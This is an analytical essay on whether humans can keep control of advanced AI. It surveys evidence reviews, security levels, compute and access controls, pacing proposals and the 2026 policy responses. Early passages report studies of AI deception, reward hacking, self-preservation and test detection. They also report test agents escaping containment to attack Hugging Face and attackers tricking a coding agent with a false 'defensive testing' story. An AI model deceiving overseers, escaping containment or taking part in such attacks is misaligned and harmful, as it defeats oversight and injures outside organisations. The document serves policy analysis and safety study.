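In the most systematic review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues identified eight properties that could help a power-seeking system escape control and examined 19 studies that had looked for them. Three of the team independently rated whether each study measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results applied outside the laboratory, and they settled differences by majority vote.

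| Property | What it means | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Pursuing complex goals independently across many kinds of task | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Misleading people to achieve a goal | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Scoring well in ways the designers did not intend | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing the wrong goal in new situations | Weakly plausible |
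| Persuasion | Changing what people believe or do | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Acting to avoid shutdown or alteration | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Recognising its own nature and circumstances | Weakly implausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copying itself without help | Speculative |

The label "weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the property is. Deception had the broadest support, with several independent demonstrations, but these used artificial situations, and the models may have been matching patterns in the prompts. Only two studies examined replication, and their results conflicted. No study rated highly for how well its findings would apply in real use. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no study of the most dangerous properties ever will, because a responsible researcher can't let a system make a real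 attempt to escape.

Sceptics can point out that the review found only weak evidence, even though researchers went looking for these behaviours and striking results attract more attention than null ones. People who expect loss of control can reply that the models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and that the evidence is weak mostly because of the tests. Uuk and colleagues also leave out the gradual loss of control that comes from relying on AI.

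The finding on situational awareness already looks doubtful for newer models. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. The two findings could both be true, since a model might detect a test from clues in its wording without knowing much about itself. Either way, test results are weaker evidence than they used to be, especially when they are reassuring.

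In May 2026, developers, officials and academics met in Singapore to set priorities for safety research. They described behaviour that undermines control as a major practical problem for testing and an early warning of loss of control. They also noted that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so people may struggle to verify the oversight. Wiener's operator has the same difficulty, which will get worse if automated research speeds up AI progress.

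In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People who expect loss of control see the incident as evidence that agents can cross boundaries their developer meant to enforce and harm outsiders. A sceptic can call it a familiar kind of security failure that better isolation would prevent. The incident is a reason to be less confident in containment, but it is much weaker evidence that systems resist being switched off, because an agent with no tendency to protect itself can still break out of a test while pursuing an ordinary task.

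In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

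Sceptics can fairly cite METR's judgement that the risk was low, but they can't assume it applies to the next model. The judgement depends mostly on limits that Anthropic and its competitors are spending billions of dollars to remove. If capabilities keep rising, developers will need better safeguards just to keep the risk at its July level.

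## The view that developers can keep control by limiting access and inputs

Many developers and policy researchers accept that powerful AI will eventually spread, but argue that a developer only needs to hold a discovery long enough for other people to prepare. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". It starts when a leading developer reaches a dangerous capability, or clearly sees it coming, and ends when criminals or terrorists get it.

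Toner was answering a stricter plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes keeping dangerous models away from such people indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and building safeguards into models. Toner objects that any fixed capability quickly becomes cheaper to reproduce. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, and their controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

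She would use the time to make attacks less harmful. Governments could, for example, stockpile protective equipment, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or help power and water companies rebuild their defences. She has more hope for controls on frontier models, because the most capable model at any time still takes an enormous computing cluster to train.

### The access effect and the performance effect

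*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a simple model of how long a lead lasts. A developer spends *i* dollars on training. The price of hardware determines how many calculations that money buys, *f*ₕ(*i*), and the quality of the algorithms determines how well the trained system performs, *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both functions improve over time, so the same performance costs less each year. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

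Each year, this progress lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also raises the performance that a given budget buys, so the biggest spenders keep reaching new capabilities first (the performance effect).

Suppose efficiency triples every year and a small developer has a hundredth of the leader's budget. The small developer will reach the leader's present level of effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) when 3ᵗ = 100, which takes about 4.2 years. By then, even if the leader's budget has not grown, it will buy 100 times as much effective compute as it does today, so the small developer will be as far behind as it is now.

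The tripling is realistic. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, cites it as the yearly gain from better algorithms in language models between 2012 and 2023. If chips also double in performance per dollar every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report, efficiency rises about 4.2-fold a year and the waits become shorter.

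| Budget compared with the leader's | Wait if efficiency triples yearly | Wait with cheaper chips as well |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| One hundredth | 4.2 years | 3.2 years |
| One ten-thousandth | 8.4 years | 6.4 years |

Leaders have also raised their spending. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. Combined with better algorithms, this makes effective compute grow 15-fold a year. If that continued for 4.2 years, the leader would have more than 80,000 times the effective compute it has today. The usefulness of its model would grow by less than that, because returns diminish and some tasks have a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more spending now brings almost no improvement on that task, and everyone else has caught up.

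Pilz and colleagues relax two false assumptions in the basic model: that everyone learns of new methods at once, and that developers can use only models they train themselves. If the leader's secrecy cut the small developer's gain from threefold to twofold a year, the wait would grow from 4.2 to 6.6 years. Distillation can shorten the wait, and the leader would eliminate it by publishing its weights.

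The time to prepare is also shorter than the wait, because preparation can begin only after the developer has noticed the capability and told someone who can act on it. Some capabilities are discovered only after the public has the model.

### Guarding weights and ideas

A developer can keep weights on a few well-defended servers and forbid anyone to copy them to a laptop. It can't confine algorithmic insights this way, because researchers need them to do their jobs. The same training method may exist in code, a slide presentation, a chat thread and the memories of fifty people.

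To find out how such insights leak, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, mainly at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They listed 44 methods of attack, most of which also threaten weights. Six are specific to insights, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation. The experts worried most about people. Workshop participants said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Some of the methods depend on the defender's carelessness with passwords or departing staff, so even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could use them.

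A thief who steals a model's weights gets one working model immediately, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips and engineers to use it.

The report proposes five levels of protection, each of which includes the ones below it.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Software that detects intruders |
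| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments, staff screening, no personal devices |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state | Isolated networks, two-person access, strict travel rules |
| 5 | A top state's highest-priority operation | On-site living quarters, no remote work, nobody in more than one top compartment |

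The first two levels cost little, and many companies may already have them. The third slows people down noticeably. The last two would change how a company works, could take years to build, and might need government help. They would also make research harder, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas and compartments keep those ideas apart. Experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought the physical protections were essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

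These levels rest on expert judgement because nobody has measured how often each one fails. They are therefore a better guide to what protection costs than to how well it works. Even perfect security would not stop a rival from finding the same idea independently, so the most expensive measures make sense only for ideas that competitors are unlikely to reach soon.

### Controlling compute

In the worked example, each tenfold cut in a follower's compute adds about 2.1 years to its wait. A government can impose such a cut by restricting chip exports or requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are. Pilz and colleagues add that officials who oversee the largest clusters could monitor the biggest training runs and quickly stop a model that was causing harm. Cloud companies have used this power before, as when Amazon's cloud division stopped hosting Parler, a far-right social network,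 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

Control of compute is concentrated enough to make this feasible. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems.

However, controls on compute work much better against a rival developer than against a terrorist who needs only a fixed level of capability. Toner says export controls are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that even nuclear controls, which had a bottleneck in enriched uranium, required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

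### Lending the tool and keeping the information

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues that developers should let people use a model without letting them copy its file. He compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building.

Publishing part of the information does not work as well. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could not use the model without that code, but those who found a substitute online could use it fully. Shevlane argues more generally that there is no "sweet spot" at which people know enough to use a technology well but not enough to misuse it. Developers also cannot stop recipients from passing the information on.

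Structured access needs two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may use the model and for what. They include vetting customers, limiting the number of requests and closing accounts. Controls on modification and copying stop users from removing the controls on use, for instance by retraining the model. Engineers have tried to protect models that run on users' own machines. One method adds weights that have no effect on performance unless someone alters the model, in which case they ruin it. Shevlane considers this kind of protection hard to achieve and prefers to keep the model on the developer's servers.

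These controls can fail. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers had told the agent that it was doing defensive security tests, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that it did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The safeguards did not prevent the attack, but Anthropic could see it, which would not have been possible if the group had been running an open-weight model on its own computers.

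Developers can also choose a level of access between fully open and fully closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends releasing models in tiers, with the degree of openness depending on risk assessments. A developer can also let outside researchers study a private model by running their analysis tools on it and sending back the results.

### Bostrom's case for and against openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considers what happens if developers share their science and code. He calls his conclusions tentative. When the paper came out, the leading companies still published much of their research.

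He worries most that openness makes the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate the leader from the rest. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build after the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead can build it and still finish first, but one with a three-month lead must skip it or fall behind. The same problem arises if safety makes a system slower. A larger field is also more likely to include someone reckless. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three rivals and 88% with twenty.

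Openness also has advantages. It reduces the chance that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. Outsiders can find safety problems that a company has missed. Bostrom thinks outside scrutiny matters more for safety than for performance, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. Competitors also have less reason to rush if they expect to share the benefits even when they lose.

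But openness does not reliably prevent a small group from gaining power. If all the research is public and only one insight is missing, a tiny team might find it.

On balance, Bostrom thinks that sharing science and code late in the race would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. He favours openness about safety methods, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and generally about a developer's goals and governance. Sharing code early may do little harm, since it would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. However, a developer can't credibly promise to keep sharing if it is able to stop later. OpenAI's later conduct supports this. Elon Musk, one of its founders, said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. The company published details of GPT-2's design in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

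A longer lead makes AI safer only if the leader spends it on safety work, and nothing obliges it to do so.

### What secrecy hides

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military codes, held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) draw lessons from this for AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They accept that hiding a design can make attacks harder. But designers who rely on secrecy tend to feel safer than they are, and attackers can still find hidden flaws. Systems improve when many outsiders look for faults and publish what they learn.

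This is a strong objection to hiding test results, safety methods and known faults. It is a weaker objection to keeping weights private, because developers do that mainly to prevent misuse, and outside scrutiny would not make a published model harder to misuse.

Security researchers also use something like Toner's buffer. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately, waits for a fix, and then publishes. The delay works because the researcher knows whom to tell and the maker has something definite to fix. No single party could issue a patch against a model that helps people design viruses, so its developer has more difficulty deciding whom to warn and how long to wait.

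### Who gets to decide

Structured access gives developers a great deal of power. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns of the dangers when capabilities spread, but also acknowledges that this might share the benefits and reduce the concentration of power.

Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also doubts that giving everyone a technology makes them equally powerful. Wider sales of handcuffs mainly help the police, who have the legal right to use them, and an employee can't use workplace surveillance software on the boss. Open release lets people use a model as they like but gives them no say in how others use it.

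In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

The episode confirms that a developer can withdraw a model it keeps on its own servers. It also weakens Shevlane's reply, because a government did set the rules, and foreign users had no say in them. Woodward and Rogoyski advise other countries to negotiate guaranteed access and to keep open-weight models as a hedge. If many countries follow that advice, withdrawing models will increase demand for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

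Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, see greater dangers in a government project that tried to control AI worldwide. They expect such a project to keep AI away from terrorists, but they rate its risks of war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule as high. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not the Barnett of Mechanize.)

### Whether the time is enough

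This view depends on defenders finishing their work before the capability spreads. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt defenders can. Operators of critical infrastructure sometimes leave software unpatched for years or decades because they can't interrupt a service or the software's maker has gone out of business. Medicine can be even slower, and many viruses have no cure. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) explores giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers have, but warns that defenders often adopt new tools more slowly.

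Giving defenders a more capable model does not always help. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defence for the same reason.

Toner concedes much of this, acknowledging that the buffer could be too short if several threats arrived within a few years, or if someone found a technique that made models already available to the public much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse. She is less hopeful that adaptation would work against loss of control, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of living with machines more capable than they are.

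Restricting AI also becomes harder over time. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that limiting who develops and uses AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such limits block useful applications along with harmful ones. If defence fails, the leading developers could agree to pause, but Pilz and colleagues think this would probably work only while few developers have the dangerous capability, and the longer a pause lasts, the more developers gain that capability through the access effect.

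## The view that some AI research must be slowed or forgone

If defenders can't prepare in the time between a discovery and its spread, the only other way to protect people is to make the discovery later, or not at all. On this view, researchers have the most control over a discovery before they make it, because nobody can undo it afterwards.

### Joy's case for giving up knowledge

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made this case in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" he compared nuclear weapons with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which he expected to produce machines more intelligent than people. A country that wanted a bomb needed rare materials and large plants that were hard to hide. With the newer technologies, Joy thought, a small group could do comparable harm with little more than knowledge. What the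 group made might also copy itself, whereas a bomb "is blown up only once". He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop seeking some of the knowledge behind them.

Joy knew this would be hard to enforce. Inspectors must distinguish forbidden work from legitimate work, and the more alike the two look, the more of everyone's research inspectors have to see. He wanted scientists to help by adopting a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and by reporting violations.

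AI development is hard to inspect because developers use the same chips, and much the same code, to train harmless and dangerous models. But it is easier to inspect than the technologies Joy feared most, because training a frontier model still takes a large data center that is hard to hide. Governments could enforce a limit on such data centers today, before the capabilities of frontier models become cheap to reproduce.

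### Bostrom's urn

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists had no way of knowing beforehand that bombs would need such hard-to-make materials.

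Even a small risk per invention adds up. If each major invention had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a black ball, the chance of 1,000 inventions including no black balls would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A civilisation that had survived 1,000 major inventions therefore could not rule out a one-in-a-thousand risk from each.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things, states can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had one. He claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false.

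He considers a general halt to invention unrealistic and very harmful, though he thinks slowing particular dangerous technologies could help. His more general remedies are stronger global governance and, for weapons that anyone could make, policing so thorough that it might require constant surveillance of everyone. He recognises that governments could abuse such powers. The urn therefore supports Joy only in part, but it does suggest an argument for early limits, because inspecting a few data centres would intrude on far fewer people than watching everyone who might misuse the result.

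People can leave a black ball in the urn only if they can tell its colour before they draw it, and Bostrom's bomb example shows how hard that can be. AGI is unusual because several companies have announced that they are trying to build it, so governments at least know which research to watch.

### Aguirre's limits

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes specific limits on AI development in "Keep the Future Human" (2025). He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would let developers build systems with one or two of these properties, such as a program that excels at designing drugs but does nothing else, and would stop them from building powerful systems with all three.

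Aguirre's main tool is a cap on compute. No developer could use more than 10²⁷ calculations to train a model, or run a system at more than 10²⁰ calculations per second. A cluster running at the second limit would reach the first in about 116 days. Developers would have to report large amounts of compute, and security features in the chips could help enforce the caps. Below the caps, he would require stricter safety evidence for more dangerous systems. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if nobody proved them careless.

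A fixed cap on compute limits capability less as algorithms improve. If their efficiency keeps tripling each year, a training run of 10²⁷ calculations two years from now will achieve what would take 9 × 10²⁷ today. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap or accept that systems below it will become more capable. The rules on liability and safety evidence have less of this problem because they depend on what a system can do.

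### What people proposed and agreed in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might advance capabilities faster than people could understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

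The blogger thezvi reported 1,224 signatures the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the programmer Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a list from the first day on which 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. The named signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. According to a count that thezvi quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind.

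The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying, "They don't want a pause." Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the wording far too mild. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it at once. The mild wording probably attracted people who would not have signed a call for a pause. The letter is therefore good evidence that many people in the companies want the option of slowing down, but weak evidence that they would accept any particular limit.

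In January, Amodei called it untenable to slow AI substantially. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet. By pacing, he meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders should confirm they had done so, not that companies should halt training.

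He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

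Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, pointed out that this did not require the company to slow its own training. Within hours, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would work inside the company. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed making the evaluators a legal requirement, along with risk assessments, audits, powers to pace the frontier, and speed limits on AI that builds better AI.

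On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the commitments as internal controls and risk reviews, outside audits, and independent review of the auditors' reports by each company's board, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The companies agreed to check their models but did not agree to improve them more slowly. Each company has until 31 December to set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six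 Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

Six days before the accord, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill that would go much further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules for it. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Their definition of superintelligence includes AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would also cover AGI.

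*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both houses. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) reports that Casar's priority for the new Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

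| | Whom it binds | To what | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's proposal | Developers and owners of large clusters, if governments adopt it | Compute caps, safety evidence, strict liability | Regulators and courts, with help from security features in chips |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nobody | Nothing; it is a request to the US government | Nobody |
| Amodei's first step | Anthropic, and OpenAI by its own promise | Giving evaluators access | The evaluators |
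| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Safety teams, audits, board reviews | Auditors the companies hire, and their boards |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Any person or company under US law, if Congress passes it | No superintelligence; a pause on advanced development | A new federal agency |

So far, nobody has accepted a binding limit on how capable its models may become or how fast.

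### Why each company keeps racing

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to a problem in game theory. Suppose two companies, A and B, compete for a market worth 100. If both pace themselves or both race, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. A disaster would cost each company 200, and its probability is 5% if both pace themselves, 20% if one races and 25% if both race. A company that races against a cautious rival can therefore expect 90 − 0.2 × 200 = 50. The table gives A's expected payoff first, then B's.

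| | B paces itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces itself** | 40, 40 | −30, 50 |
| **A races** | 50, −30 | 0, 0 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 0, although each would have got 40 if both had held back.

Suppose the two companies agree to pace themselves and let inspectors in. If inspectors catch a company cheating early, they make it return to the agreed pace, and both companies get 40. If this is the only consequence, a company still does better by cheating, because it gets 50 if it isn't caught and the same 40 if it is. With a fine of 30, a company that cheats can expect 10*d* + 50(1 − *d*), where *d* is the probability that inspectors catch it. This is less than 40 once *d* is above 25%. A fine of 90 would deter cheating with any chance of detection above 10%. Moderately good inspection can therefore be enough, but only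 with a penalty, which the White House accord lacks.

Penalties matter less if the companies fear disaster more. Suppose a disaster would cost each company 400. Against a cautious rival, pacing is worth 30 and racing only 10, but against a rival that races, pacing loses 70 and racing loses 50. Each company then wants to do whatever the other does, and should pace if it is more than 50% sure that the other will. Inspectors can help even without a fine, because they give each company a reason to trust the other. In this example, a company does better by pacing alongside a cautious rival once a disaster would cost it more than about 267. Above 800, it should pace even if its rival races.

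Aguirre's liability rules could help by making a company pay for more of the harm it causes. A company otherwise considers mainly its own losses, which can't exceed what it is worth, while a disaster could cost the public far more. But the worst disasters could leave no courts to collect damages, so liability would have to work mainly through insurance and claims over smaller accidents.

Trust also becomes harder as the number of companies grows. The accord has six signatories. If each company were 90% sure that any other given company would hold back, and their choices were independent, it could be only 59% sure that all five others would.

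Inspectors would have to look for algorithmic insights as well as chips, and the insights are much harder to find. This is why Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies. Their access doesn't slow anyone down today, but it could make a future limit enforceable.

### Rivals abroad and companies at home

American companies and officials fear that if they slow down, China will take the lead. The founders of Mechanize, who think nobody can hold back such a valuable technology, would expect that result. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president turned down proposals for cooperation in October, although the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

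The objection is strong against a long halt by one country but weaker against a slowdown shorter than that country's lead. Amodei would protect the lead with export controls on chips while seeking an agreement. Sanders and Casar also want export controls, but to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

For an agreement with China, each government would need to believe that the other feared losing control of AI or being caught breaking the agreement. Each would also need inspectors to confirm what the other was doing, but neither would have to trust the other's intentions. Nobody has yet shown that inspectors could verify what happens in secret military projects.

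A second objection is that a slowdown could benefit the market leaders if the rules kept smaller competitors from catching up. In most industries, competitors who agreed to develop their products more slowly would be suspected of running a cartel, and Amodei says companies need government support partly because of antitrust law. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic employees supplied a little under half of the letter's early signatures, and Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape its wording. Willison, discussing an open letter in favour of open-weight models that Anthropic did not sign, notes that the company has also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which helps competitors catch up.

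The companies also have reasons to oppose a slowdown. They have invested enormous sums in the expectation of rapid growth, and many of their employees own shares. Because their motives are mixed, they are a poor guide to whether a proposal is good, and it makes more sense to ask which companies each rule would burden most. A cap on the largest training runs would restrict the leading companies and leave small ones free to grow, whereas audits and licences that cost every company about the same would be hardest on small ones. If the leading companies support only audits and licences, that is a reason to be more suspicious of them.

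### Delayed benefits and sudden jumps

A slowdown would also delay any benefits from AI. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Supporters of limits reply that much of this work doesn't need AGI. Aguirre would still let researchers use powerful but specialised tools for medicine and science. This only partly answers the objection, because general systems may find cures that specialised ones miss, and nobody knows how many.

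Amodei thinks safety researchers can now make good use of extra time. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and that studying them to learn about dangerous agents would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

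A pause could also make later progress more sudden. Suppose governments banned larger training runs for two years, but companies kept buying chips and improving their algorithms at the usual rate. Effective compute at the frontier has been growing about 15-fold a year, so when the ban ended, a developer could increase its effective compute 225-fold in one step. The developer would be no further ahead than without the ban, but nobody would have had the chance to learn from the models in between.

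The size of the jump would depend on what the ban covers. If companies stopped adding chips but continued to improve their algorithms threefold a year, the jump would be 9-fold. It would be smaller still if the ban also covered the experiments used to find better algorithms, but inspectors would then have to examine everyday research as well as a few huge training runs.

Governments could avoid most of the jump by raising the limit in steps instead of lifting it all at once. For example, they could let effective compute grow fourfold a year, and allow each increase only after evaluators had tested the previous generation of models. Growth that now takes two years would take almost four, and researchers would have time to study the models at each step. Regulators would need a reliable way to measure effective compute, which depends partly on algorithms that companies want to keep secret.

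## The view that society keeps control through how it adopts AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people have more control over AI when they decide what to use it for than when they limit its training. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

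### From invention to changed institutions

They divide the spread of AI into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations, laws and habits eventually change to fit. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it and some reasons it takes time.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
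|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Product | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | A system that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | People building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

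Narayanan uses self-driving cars to show how slow adoption can hold back invention. Better software let the cars drive in more places and collect more data, which led to better software, but this cycle took over two decades because mistakes on real streets are dangerous. The program AlphaZero, by contrast, learned chess in only a few hours by playing against itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that control lies in the later stages, because AI helps or harms people only once someone uses it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they point out that malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices discourage doctors from handing decisions to a chatbot. These limits lie outside the chatbot, so making it more capable would not remove them. Society could therefore still control the consequences of an idea even after researchers lost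 control of the idea itself.

This view is partly a recommendation, because liability restrains doctors only while courts and legislators keep it in force. Companies that sell medical AI would gain from looser liability rules.

### What the 2026 restatement concedes

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, but they still think people and organisations will set the pace of change. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor emphasised that control did not require drastic policies, but the new essay calls for "dramatic institutional change".

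Kapoor and colleagues criticise both people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from disruption. In medicine, for example, an enthusiast might predict that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic might reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow, but ask whether drug testing could become faster and more efficient.

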